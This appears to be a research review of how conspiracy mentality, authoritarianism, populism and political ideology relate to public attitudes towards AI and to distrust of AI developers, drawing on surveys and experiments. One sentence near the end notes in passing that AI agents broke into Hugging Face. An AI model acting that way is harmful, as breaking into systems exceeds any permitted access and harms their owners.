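The survey by Uscinski and colleagues is good evidence that a general tendency toward conspiracy thinking exists. It covered 39 theories, ranging from the belief that Osama bin Laden is still alive, which 5 per cent of respondents accepted, to the belief that more than one person was behind the assassination of President Kennedy, which 56 per cent accepted. General conspiracy thinking correlated significantly with every theory, and it was the strongest and most consistent predictor when the researchers included all 15 traits in one model. The traits that correlated with general conspiracy thinking were mostly the same ones that correlated, on average, with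 the specific theories, so the general measure behaved much like an average of many particular beliefs.

But a general measure could behave like an average either because the mindset produces the beliefs or because the beliefs produce one another, so that a person who accepts several of them comes to sound suspicious in general. Arturo Bertero, Matt Williams and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities using survey answers from nearly 30,000 people in 17 national samples. As Dolan (2026) describes in *New psychology research challenges a popular explanation for why conspiracy theories cluster*, they treated each survey question as a point in a network and drew a line between two points if the answers were still related after allowing for every other answer. If the mindset produces the beliefs, the questions about it should be at the centre of the network, and there should be few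 strong lines between specific beliefs.

An invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose that general conspiracy thinking correlates at 0.44 with each of two beliefs, and is the only reason that the same people tend to hold both. The two beliefs should then correlate with each other at 0.44², or about 0.19, and the link should vanish once a researcher controls for conspiracy thinking. If they actually correlate at 0.35, the link that remains is

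(0.35 − 0.44²) / (1 − 0.44²) ≈ 0.19

and something else must connect them. Imperfect measurement of the mindset would also leave a link, but a small one. For a scale as reliable as the one in the American survey, which had an alpha of 0.86, it would be about 0.04.

Bertero's team found that the conspiracy mindset was generally distinct from belief in specific theories, but was not consistently at the centre of those beliefs. Its position varied between the three sets of surveys they used, which had different questionnaires and asked about different theories. The finding is tentative because it may reflect the questionnaires as much as the people who answered them, and because the researchers designed the analysis after the data had been collected. Still, it casts doubt on the common assumption that a person's beliefs about particular plots grow out of one underlying suspicion. It doesn't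 contradict the American survey, because a mindset can correlate with every belief without being what connects them.

Studies that follow people over time suggest that conspiracy thinking is partly stable and partly changeable. Dolan describes one in which researchers surveyed American voters five times around the 2020 presidential election. Conspiracy beliefs about the opposing party rose among Trump's voters and fell among Biden's, while general conspiracy mentality hardly changed. Williams and others have also found that when people come to believe one conspiracy theory more strongly, their belief in others later rises slightly.

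*On the Usefulness of the Conspiracy Mentality Concept* defends the concept by arguing that general statements are a purer measure than specific theories, because they are typically neither true nor false and don't favour one political side. This matters for AI because news can turn a baseless accusation into a documented one, as the story of the German wiki did. A general questionnaire largely avoids this problem, but it can't show whether a person believes the particular accusation. *On Different Operationalizations and Conceptualizations of the Tendency to Believe in Conspiracy* (2024) separates a disposition to believe conspiracy theories, belief in the popular ones as a group, and belief in a single theory. Stein's team measured the disposition, whereas the belief that AI developers hide dangers would be a single belief, so linking the two requires separate evidence.

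If a single mindset underlies these beliefs, then based on the American survey, the belief that AI developers hide dangers should correlate at around 0.4 with conspiracy thinking, and party should matter little at first. Party identity correlated very weakly or not at all with belief in theories about 5G, mobile phones and the drug industry, which are the closest comparisons. It predicted belief strongly when a theory accused party figures or when party leaders promoted it. Republicans and Democrats have already diverged in their trust of AI companies since 2024, and President Trump has called warnings about rogue AI a hoax. On this evidence, the belief that developers hide dangers is likely to become more partisan as politicians take sides, even if people's natural level of suspicion stays the same.

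If beliefs instead support one another, the best predictor of believing that AI developers hide dangers may be a related belief rather than a trait. Someone who thinks that social media companies buried research on harm to teenagers, or that drug companies hide side effects, can easily imagine an AI company doing something similar. This person could still score low on conspiracy mentality. A survey covering several industries would show whether suspicion of AI companies is more closely associated with suspicion of other companies or with belief in conspiracies in general, including ones about aliens and assassinations.

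Belief in a cover-up can also connect other beliefs. Dolan mentions a study in which people who accepted one claim about Osama bin Laden were more likely to accept another that contradicted it. A broader belief that the authorities were covering something up largely explained the link.

Someone who firmly believes only that AI companies are hiding something might accept both that they hide how dangerous their models are and that they hide how poorly the models work, without having thought much about either claim. Researchers could find such people by asking about both.

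## Surveys of authoritarianism, populism and political ideology

Whether authoritarians and conservatives like AI depends mostly on what the AI is for. Authoritarian people in Germany and Britain tend to favour AI surveillance, but those in Britain are less favourable than others towards driverless cars. Nearly all of these surveys measured attitudes to the technology, not to the companies behind it, so they are only indirect evidence about who distrusts AI developers.

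### Why authoritarians might fear AI or welcome it

In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Ana Jovančević and colleagues use Karen Stenner's work to suggest that authoritarians may be sceptical of AI, because they value order and sameness and AI disrupts settled ways of working and learning. They argue that AI should also appeal to authoritarians because it can pick out a face in a crowd and catch people who break rules. They predict that right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) will go with more positive attitudes to AI.

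Stenner treats authoritarianism as a predisposition that has little effect until people perceive a "normative threat", a sign that society no longer agrees on its values or that its leaders no longer deserve respect. Authoritarians then become less tolerant of difference and more supportive of coercion. People with the opposite predisposition do not, and may become more tolerant. Stenner does not expect personal misfortunes, such as losing a job, to have this effect.

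The theory therefore predicts different reactions to different AI-risk narratives. A warning that fake videos will leave citizens unable to agree on basic facts, or a story about a government that has lost control of AI companies, describes a normative threat and should widen the gap between authoritarians and other people. A warning that AI will take the reader's job should not have this effect. Forecasts of human extinction are harder to classify, because extinction threatens everyone's life but not their agreement about values. Experts' public disagreement over these forecasts might be more of a normative threat than the forecasts themselves.

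Authoritarians who feel this kind of threat should want more control over AI, but they won't necessarily trust its developers less. They may see the developers as a cause of the disorder or as people who could help restore order.

Stenner's theory also allows a stable trait to produce changing attitudes. Suppose that the coefficient linking authoritarianism to support for strict control of AI is 0.05 among people who perceive no normative threat and 0.35 among people who do. If half the public feels threatened, a survey will find a coefficient of about 0.20. If alarming news raises that share to 80 per cent, the coefficient will be

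0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.29

although nobody has become more authoritarian. None of the surveys below measured normative threat, so they can't test this prediction.

### Surveillance, welfare and driverless cars

*AI Takeover… doesn't sound that bad!* (Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues, 2022), a German online survey of 1,027 people, provides the clearest evidence of mixed feelings. It used a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions at once and infers each attitude from a group of answers. The model tested whether authoritarianism predicts positive and negative attitudes to technology, whether these predict attitudes to AI in general, and whether those in turn predict attitudes to AI in surveillance, vehicles and robots.

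More authoritarian people held both more positive and more negative attitudes to technology. When Asbrock and colleagues combined all the paths in their model, authoritarianism had a strong positive relationship with attitudes to AI surveillance, a small positive one with attitudes to self-driving vehicles, and no significant one with attitudes to robots.

A total near zero can hide two real effects. Suppose that people one standard deviation higher on authoritarianism score 0.30 higher on positive attitudes to technology and 0.25 higher on negative ones, and that each kind of attitude changes approval of robots by 0.40 in its own direction. The total effect is then

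0.30 × 0.40 − 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.02

These invented figures show how a survey could find no difference between authoritarians and other people even when authoritarians had stronger feelings on both sides.

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, a report in the British Social Attitudes series, asked people how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. They subtracted each person's concern from the perceived benefit to get a score from -3 to 3. The table compares the most libertarian third of respondents with the most authoritarian third, and the most left-wing third with the most right-wing. "Libertarian" here means socially liberal and has little to do with free markets.

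| Use of AI | Libertarian | Authoritarian | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Deciding who can claim welfare | -0.5 | 0.2 | -0.6 | 0.2 |
| Judging whether a borrower will repay | 0.0 | 0.3 | -0.1 | 0.4 |
| Large language models such as ChatGPT | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mental health chatbots | -0.6 | -0.5 | -0.7 | -0.4 |
| Detecting the risk of cancer | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
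| Robotic care assistants | 0.1 | -0.2 | -0.1 | 0.0 |
| Driverless cars | -0.4 | -0.9 | -0.7 | -0.7 |

Authoritarians viewed AI more favourably than libertarians did mainly when institutions used it to judge or watch other people. The pattern held when Sippy and colleagues controlled for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education. The coefficient for authoritarianism was 0.52 for facial recognition and 0.40 for welfare decisions, but -0.17 for driverless cars and about zero for cancer detection and care robots. Politics and demographics together explained only 16 per cent of the variance for facial recognition, 9 per cent for welfare, and 5 per cent or less for each of the other uses.

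The result for facial recognition probably partly reflects attitudes to the police rather than to AI. The standard British scale of authoritarianism includes statements about obeying the law and sentencing criminals more harshly, so high scorers are likely to favour anything that helps to catch criminals. Researchers could check this by asking the same people what they think of police officers searching through photographs by hand.

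The reasons people chose support this interpretation. Only 9 per cent of the authoritarian third worried that facial recognition would discriminate against some groups, compared with 25 per cent of the libertarian third. But authoritarians were more likely to worry that police jobs would be lost (44 per cent, compared with 38 per cent). They seem to have been thinking about the officers who would use the system, and perhaps not at all about the company that would supply it.

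In the German study, authoritarians were slightly more favourable to self-driving vehicles than other Germans, while in the British study they were less favourable than other Britons. The studies used different measures of authoritarianism, and their surveys were at least three years apart, so differences between the two countries may not explain much of the contradiction.

### Whether authoritarianism works differently in men and women

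Jovančević and colleagues surveyed 472 Serbian adults about ChatGPT. The average age was 25, and 72 per cent were women. The researchers recruited them through social media and with the help of students at the University of Niš, who earned course credit. Participants responded to nine statements on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), three on social dominance orientation (SDO), and 17 on ChatGPT as a personal assistant, a learning tool, a risk to people's thinking and a danger to humanity.

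According to the paper's abstract, right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO) were associated with more negative attitudes among men but more positive ones among women. The detailed results only partly support this. Among women, RWA did not directly predict a significantly more positive view on any measure, and it directly predicted the belief that ChatGPT is a danger to humanity. SDO was associated with a more positive general attitude to AI in both sexes. The coefficients were almost the same, but only the one for women was statistically significant, because the sample included more women.

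The researchers did not test whether the coefficients for men and women differed from each other. A rough test is possible from what they published. Dividing a coefficient by the number of standard errors that its p-value implies gives its standard error. For the path from SDO to the belief that ChatGPT harms people's thinking, the standard errors are about 0.080 for men and 0.047 for women, so the difference between the two coefficients, in standard errors, is

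(0.221 + 0.110) / √(0.080² + 0.047²) ≈ 3.6

A difference of about 2 or more is statistically significant. The next table gives the result for each direct path from RWA or SDO that the paper lists. An asterisk marks coefficients that are significant on their own.

| Path | Men | Women | Difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWA to positive attitudes to AI | -0.21* | -0.04 | 1.6 |
| RWA to "ChatGPT harms thinking" | 0.32* | 0.09 | at least 2.1 |
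| RWA to "ChatGPT is a danger to humanity" | 0.09 | 0.13* | 0.5 |
| SDO to positive attitudes to AI | 0.17 | 0.16* | 0.1 |
| SDO to "ChatGPT harms thinking" | 0.22* | -0.11* | 3.6 |

The sex difference for RWA seems unlikely to replicate as the abstract describes it. The coefficients for men and women have the same sign on all three outcomes, and only one pair differs by more than chance would easily explain. The SDO result on harm to thinking is stronger, but SDO was measured poorly. Its three statements had an alpha of 0.36, so two people with the same score may have agreed with quite different statements. An alpha this low would also shrink a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.18.

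The number of paths tested is another reason for caution. The researchers started with a model that included every possible path, then removed those that were not significant. Ten traits and abilities, nine interactions with AI literacy and six outcomes make 114 paths for each sex, or 228 in all. About 11 of these would be significant by chance if no real effects existed, and the final model has 24. Perhaps half of the findings about traits are therefore due to chance, and it is impossible to tell which.

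The abstract may describe authoritarian women as more positive about AI because of an interaction between right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and AI literacy. Among women, the coefficient linking RWA to positive attitudes fell by about 0.20 for each standard deviation increase in AI literacy. It was around 0.16 for women one standard deviation below average in literacy and -0.24 for those one standard deviation above. Among women who knew little about AI, the more authoritarian ones liked it more. However, the literacy test had only four questions.

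A second study, with 117 Serbians and 112 Germans, had samples too small for the researchers to divide the main analysis by sex, so it did not settle the matter. In the Serbian group, neither RWA nor SDO predicted anything in the final model. This is weak evidence against the earlier results, since a study of 117 people would miss a true coefficient of 0.16 more than half the time. In the German group, RWA was associated with negative attitudes to AI (0.25) and with the belief that ChatGPT harms thinking (0.22), but also with the belief that it is a good learning tool (0.22). This looks like the ambivalence that Asbrock and colleagues found. Germans with high SDO were less likely to see ChatGPT as a useful assistant (-0.23), whereas in the first study SDO was associated with liking AI.

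The belief that ChatGPT is a danger to humanity is the outcome closest to risk perception. In the first study, its coefficient with RWA averages about 0.12 across the two sexes, which is small but consistent. Respondents could hold this belief and still think well of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but they were not asked about the company.

### From conservative aversion to a more mixed picture

Five years ago, American data suggested that conservatives were most averse to AI. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) asked 400 Mechanical Turk users how comfortable they would be relying on AI. After controlling for age, sex, income and education, more socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases (-0.13) or drives cars (-0.19).

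Perceived risk statistically accounted for most of the link between conservatism and lower comfort. For cars, the coefficient was 0.21 from conservatism to perceived risk and -0.76 from perceived risk to comfort. Their product is -0.16, out of a total effect of -0.20. Castelo and Ward attribute this to conservatives being more sensitive to threat, but acknowledge that their data also fit other causal orders.

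Participants in that study had first read a warning that AI might decide humans were no longer useful and start to hurt them, which conservatives might have taken more seriously. Castelo and Ward left the warning out of their next two studies and still found more aversion to AI among conservatives. In one, conservatism predicted the perceived risk of an AI driver (0.27) but not of an AI that recommends music (0.04). In the other, which covered 27 tasks, the coefficient for trust in AI on the more serious tasks was only -0.04, too small to matter in practice. The researchers also tried to persuade conservatives with arguments for medical AI based on patriotism and tradition, but these worked no better than arguments based on fairness.

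Later surveys do not show a general conservative aversion to AI. In Britain, right-wing respondents saw more net benefit than left-wing ones in seven of the eight uses, mainly because the left was more concerned. The two groups did not differ on driverless cars. For mental health chatbots, about the same share of each side saw a benefit (36 per cent of the left, 35 per cent of the right), but 68 per cent of the left was concerned, compared with 59 per cent of the right. In the United States, Democrats have become more distrustful of AI companies than Republicans since 2024.

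Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "right-wing". Castelo and Ward concentrated on social conservatism, while the British left-right scale measures economic views. The British authoritarian scale is closer to social conservatism, and its results on driverless cars match the American ones. Definitions can't be the whole explanation, because Castelo and Ward got similar results when they used fiscal conservatism instead.

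The British economic scale is more relevant to distrust of developers than any other measure in this section. It includes the statement that big business benefits owners at the expense of workers, so a left-wing score partly reflects distrust of companies. For every use where the survey offered job losses as a concern, left-wing respondents were more likely than right-wing ones to choose it, by 62 to 44 per cent for care robots. Schepman and Rodway found that people who distrust corporations are more negative about AI's drawbacks. If distrust of AI developers is mainly distrust of large companies, economic ideology should predict it better than authoritarianism does.

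In Israel, attitudes to AI in government may depend more on which party is in power than on ideology. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023, during mass protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. People in the centre and on the left were warmer towards AI in government decisions, and less afraid of it, than people on the right. Within the centre-left group, those who felt unable to influence politics supported it more. They may have seen AI as a check on ministers they feared. If so, the difference between left and right could shrink or reverse under a left-wing government, but one survey taken during the protests can't test this.

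Other findings are just as inconsistent. Gur and colleagues cite one study in which the right was more favourable to automated decisions by government, and another in which the left was more favourable to AI in policing, the opposite of the British result. In a study of 502 people in Taiwan, Wen and Chen found that ideology had little effect on how people saw the benefits of AI, but that those who respected scientific authority saw AI more favourably. *Autonomy and control*, by Cui and van Esch, found that liberals preferred AI checkouts to ordinary self-service ones, while conservatives had no preference.

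*A political divide in AI perception?*, a review of 21 studies, identifies two main explanations in this research. One is that people accept AI when its purpose fits their values, and the other is that conservatives are more sensitive to threat. Value fit explains more of the survey results described here. Sensitivity to threat should make conservatives wary of any consequential AI, including systems that could wrongly accuse people of crimes, yet 63 per cent of people on the British left worried about false accusations from facial recognition, compared with 45 per cent on the right. The threat explanation could still hold if conservatives fear crime more than mistaken software, but it would then make much the same predictions as value fit.

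### Populists and AI in government

In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, König (2022) surveyed 1,115 people from an online panel in Germany about three roles for AI: routine administration, helping politicians to decide, and deciding in their place. Populist views were unrelated to support for the first two roles and were associated with less support for the third, even though populists think politicians serve themselves and so might be expected to favour replacing them with machines.

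Few Germans of any outlook supported AI making decisions in place of politicians, and only about 10 per cent scored 3 or more out of 5 on support for it. People who believed most strongly in pluralism and open disagreement were against it. Support was higher among those who thought politics should give people whatever they want at the time, and among those happy to leave politics to professionals. People who wanted experts to govern were no more supportive than anyone else, perhaps because they had human experts in mind.

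König's measure of populism covered the belief that politics should carry out the single true will of the people as directly as possible but, unlike the usual measure, deliberately left out hostility to elites. König measured discontent with politicians separately and found no clear link to support for AI. So the populists in this survey may have rejected government by AI because they thought a machine can't express the will of the people, not because they distrusted the companies that would build it.

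AI might also influence populism. Manschein's (2023) master's thesis, *AI and the Future of Politics*, starts from the hypothesis that exposure to AI makes people anxious about their future status, which could make populism more attractive. However, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Western Europeans in jobs more exposed to AI are less likely to support the populist right and more likely to support the mainstream right. It argues that these workers expect the wage gains from AI to outweigh the threat to their jobs. That expectation could weaken if AI starts to replace them, and the finding concerns votes, not trust in AI developers.

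### Less democratic countries accept AI more

Populations under less democratic governments tend to have a better opinion of AI. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores each country from 0 to 10. Each additional point of democracy went with acceptance of AI that was 0.133 points lower. Between a country that scores 4 and one that scores 9, this predicts a difference of

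5 × 0.133 ≈ 0.67

but the difference falls to 0.23 once the researchers allow for each country's wealth, age, education, share of women and knowledge of AI. For trust in AI, the same controls reduce the coefficient from -0.179 to -0.044, which is no longer statistically significant. The results were similar without China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom.

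Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to opaque decisions from authorities may accept them from a machine, or that citizens learn to defend whatever institutions they live under. Both explanations rely on deference, but distrust of officials could produce the same pattern. Gur and colleagues cite a study that found more support for AI decisions in corrupt countries, where people may prefer a machine to an official who takes bribes.

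These results don't show that authoritarian individuals like AI, because a correlation between countries can have the opposite sign from the correlation between people within each country. Authoritarians in every country could be warier of AI than their compatriots, even if people in less democratic countries were more favourable on average for some other reason, such as fast economic growth. Jovančević's second study is also a small counterexample to the pattern between countries. Its Serbian participants scored much higher on RWA than its German participants and were less positive about AI, although Serbia is the less democratic country. However, neither sample was representative of its country.

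### Deference to authority and suspicion of elites

RWA includes deference, but only to some authorities. *AuAu* (2026), a paper that tests AI language models for authoritarian leanings, draws on psychological research in which authoritarians support authorities who belong to their own group and uphold its norms. On this account, the effect of RWA on trust in AI developers should depend on whether people see the developers as part of their group.

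Ruth, a hypothetical retired army officer, scores high on both right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and populism. If a general told her that an AI weapon was safe, she would probably believe it. If a San Francisco chief executive said the same, she might suspect a cover-up, because she thinks people like him despise people like her. But if a president she had voted for then praised the company as a national asset, she might start to trust it, even though her personality had not changed. Many Republicans may have become less distrustful of AI companies after January 2025 for a similar reason.

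Research on politics in general suggests that people like Ruth are not rare. PsyPost's *A psychological need for certainty is associated with radical right voting* describes the hypothesis that people who can't tolerate ambiguity develop a need for certainty, which makes both right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and populist attitudes appealing to them. PsyPost's *Simplistic thinking and rejecting democracy* reports that authoritarianism and distrust of elites were both associated with antidemocratic attitudes, especially among people who saw the political system as illegitimate. Bruder and colleagues found that RWA predicted many conspiracy beliefs, so deference doesn't stop authoritarians from suspecting plots.

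If deference raises Ruth's trust in AI companies and suspicion of elites lowers it, the two could cancel out, as they do in the invented example about robots. A researcher who measured only RWA might then find no relationship and conclude that authoritarianism didn't matter. Measuring populist attitudes would also help, provided the questions covered business leaders as well as politicians. Researchers should also ask respondents whether they see the current government as legitimate, because an authoritarian who does may trust the companies the government favours.

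None of these surveys directly tested whether authoritarians trust AI companies or believe that the companies hide dangers. They also did not use the child-rearing questions, which would help to separate a preference for order from conservative politics.

They also didn't measure left-wing authoritarianism, which combines hostility to established elites with a willingness to silence opponents and impose equality by force. Left-wing authoritarians have an obvious reason to distrust rich technology companies, but they would tend to score low on the RWA scale because they reject traditional norms. If authoritarians on both sides distrust AI developers more than other people do, a correlation with RWA alone would understate the effect and could miss it entirely.

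## Experiments that change what people are told

Unlike a survey, an experiment can show whether a belief about AI causes distrust, because researchers randomly assign people to groups that read different things. If the groups then differ greatly, the reading is probably the cause. Researchers have repeatedly changed people's views of AI this way since 2024, but nobody seems to have tested whether people with a strong conspiracy mentality are easier to convince that AI developers hide dangers.

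A correlation between suspicion and belief in a cover-up can't show whether suspicious people are more receptive to accusations. Suppose that this belief averages 4.5 out of 7 among suspicious people and 2.5 among trusting people, and that an accusing article raises both averages by 0.6. Suspicious people believe in the cover-up more, but the article had the same effect on both groups. If it had raised the average by 1.0 among suspicious people and 0.2 among trusting people, suspicious people would have been more receptive. Psychologists call a trait that changes the size of an effect a moderator.

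### Apps that act alone or serve their makers

In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, people who thought AI was autonomous, or that its interests differed from those of its users, were more likely to hold AI conspiracy beliefs. The team then ran three experiments to test whether these views cause the beliefs.

In one experiment, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an invented AI that recommends products in a shopping app. The researchers randomly varied two parts of the description: whether ShopWise needed instructions from users or worked on its own, and whether it served the interests of users or the app's developers. Participants imagined using it and then rated five statements from 1 to 7. One statement was that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information to control society.

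People who read that ShopWise needed instructions averaged 2.83 on these statements, and people who read that it worked alone averaged 3.74. Dividing the gap by the typical spread of scores within the groups gives a standardized difference, d, which allows comparisons between studies:

d = (3.74 − 2.83) / 1.54 ≈ 0.59

If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version has a 66 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen reader of the other version, compared with 50 per cent if the description made no difference. The effect is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28, slightly more than the average of about 0.25 that Uscinski and colleagues found between populism and belief in specific conspiracy theories. A short description of an invented app therefore mattered about as much as a long-standing political outlook, though people answered within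 minutes of reading it.

The other two experiments used ChatBanker, an invented chatbot in a banking app, and a revised version of ShopWise.

| Experiment | Participants | Conspiracy belief if the AI needs users' input, and if it doesn't | d | Conspiracy belief if the AI serves users, and if it serves the company | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise | 400 Americans | 2.83, 3.74 | 0.59 | 2.97, 3.61 | 0.41 |
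| ChatBanker | 400 Americans | 2.59, 3.13 | 0.35 | 2.60, 3.10 | 0.33 |
| ShopWise, revised | 400 Americans and 397 Chinese | 2.73, 3.43 | 0.43 | 2.70, 3.45 | 0.47 |

All six effects are statistically significant and in the direction the researchers predicted. But every average is below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so most groups only became less firm in rejecting the plots.

The results about whose interests the AI serves are the most relevant to distrust of developers. Readers were told only that a company had built the AI for its own benefit, which is true of most products, yet they became more willing to believe that someone was using it to control society. However, the score again combines belief in plots by people with belief in plots by AI, so some of the increase may be suspicion of the AI itself.

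It is less clear that autonomy itself makes people suspicious. Ratings of the AI's autonomy rose by 1.44 points in the original ShopWise experiment, by 0.52 for ChatBanker and by 1.93 for the revised ShopWise. If perceived autonomy were all that mattered, the revised ShopWise should have raised conspiracy belief the most, but the original raised it more. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions of autonomy involved possible invasions of privacy. A participant who expects an app to gather data without asking has some reason to agree with a statement about collecting personal information.

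### Americans, Chinese and the role of threat

The revised ShopWise experiment also found that Americans held stronger AI conspiracy beliefs than Chinese participants, and differences in privacy concern statistically accounted for some of the gap. This fits Kiss and Rosa-García's finding that people in less democratic countries accept AI more. But the Chinese participants were almost seven years younger on average, and 92 per cent of them had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 57 per cent of the Americans, so the two groups' beliefs may differ for reasons other than nationality.

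Zhao and colleagues predicted that autonomy would alarm Americans more than Chinese participants, because Americans worry more about privacy, but they found no significant difference. Whose interests the app served, however, mattered much more in China (d of about 0.81) than in the United States (about 0.23). Chinese participants also took more notice of this part of the description, which changed their ratings of how well the AI's interests matched users' about twice as much as it changed Americans' ratings. That could explain some of the difference between the countries, but probably not all of it. Perhaps many Americans assume that a shopping app serves its developers, whatever they read about it.

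The researchers expected perceived threat to society to mediate both effects. The results were inconsistent:

| Experiment | Indirect effect of autonomy through threat | Indirect effect of matching interests through threat |
|---|---|---|
| ShopWise | 0.092, significant | −0.046, not significant |
| ChatBanker | 0.028, not significant | −0.073, significant |
| ShopWise, revised | 0.078, significant | −0.154, significant |

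The reversal between the first two experiments may be due to chance. The two estimates for autonomy differ by about 1.7 standard errors and the two for matching interests by about 0.7, while a significant difference usually requires at least 2. When Zhao and colleagues pooled all their samples, both indirect effects were significant. Their table of pooled results shows a negative effect of autonomy on conspiracy belief and a positive effect of matching interests. Every individual study found the opposite, so the table presumably swaps the two labels. With the labels corrected, threat accounts for about 35 per cent of the effect of autonomy and 59 per cent of the effect of matching interests.

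Even the pooled result doesn't show whether feeling threatened or believing in conspiracies comes first, because the experiments randomly assigned which description people read, but not how threatened they felt.

### Warnings about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested material closer to real news about AI risk than invented apps are. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI destroying humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality.

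The extinction headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The experiments gave little support to critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction for the number of tests, but a larger experiment found no such drop.

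Hoes and Gilardi did not measure trust in AI companies. One of their 19 outcomes concerned conspiracies, but the article's main text doesn't report the result. They have published their data, so other researchers could check that result.

There is some evidence that frightening articles lower people's trust in safety work without much changing whom they blame. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. But when they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, the developer's average rank hardly changed.

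The drop on society is more reliable than the drop on safety testing, because participants answered the same question about society before and after reading. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing the second time, which could explain some of that drop. Another 718 people in the study answered the same questions but read neutral explanations of AI, and comparing the two groups would help settle this. The ranking is also limited, because a person who came to blame everyone more, including developers, would give the same ranking as before.

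Larger changes are possible among people who choose to attend an event on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a discussion at Harvard University of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while no self-described expert raised theirs. The study had no control group, and people who attend such a discussion are probably readier than most to take it seriously. Still, the results suggest that people's prior knowledge may matter more than their personal characteristics.

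### Which warnings move people to act

A warning can worry people more without leading them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages and asking for the most and least compelling.

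This method, called MaxDiff, forces people to choose, so they can't rate everything highly. In a simple version of the scoring, a message shown 1,000 times and picked as best 350 times and as worst 150 times gets (350 − 150) / 1,000 = 0.20. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six themes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to the oldest respondents and to Trump voters.

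These results don't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, who found that headlines about extinction changed how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues instead asked what people would act on, and compared messages only with each other, so even the lowest-scoring message might move people more than no message. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. Each theme was represented by only three messages, and mental health did poorly largely because of one of them, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore".

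The people who ran the test want stronger regulation. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They therefore have a reason to find out which messages work. They say that warnings of mortal danger moved them personally, so the low score for extinction was an inconvenient finding for them, though they also gave psychological reasons to expect it. Extinction might score better now, because the fieldwork took place in October 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before most Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival.

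None of the six themes was about companies hiding dangers. After the events of 2026, that would be an obvious one to add.

### Two audiences described as receptive

Trippenbach and colleagues also name two groups as the easiest to mobilise. Both come from an earlier Seismic survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. For each of 15 pairs of opposing statements, respondents said where they stood between the two, and a statistical model sorted people with similar answers into 20 groups.

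"Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated, politically active and heavy users of AI. They trust it more than most people, but are twice as likely as the average respondent to say it could soon do almost all of their job. "World Guardians" are richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions often, and tend to mistrust AI developers. Sixty per cent of them want more regulation, the highest share of any group.

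World Guardians show that distrust of AI developers doesn't always come from alienation. They are comfortable, engaged citizens, similar to the college graduates who distrusted AI's leaders in Quinnipiac's poll. Across the five countries, 42 per cent of respondents thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they do.

But the survey doesn't show that either group is more receptive to warnings. Seismic singled out groups whose members were already worried about AI and inclined to take political action, then described them as promising targets. The message test used different respondents and did not compare the two groups with anyone else. A World Guardian may already be too worried for another message to have any effect, while a less anxious person might respond strongly to a first warning, like the newcomers at Harvard.

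### When beliefs about AI cause distrust

Most research on this subject treats distrust as a trait that shapes opinions of AI. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, found that opinions of AI can also affect distrust. They began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Tognetti (2026), in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*, dates the survey to April and May 2021, before ChatGPT existed. More people expected AI to replace jobs than to create them, and those who expected it to replace jobs were less satisfied with democracy, even after the researchers controlled for political views and other factors.

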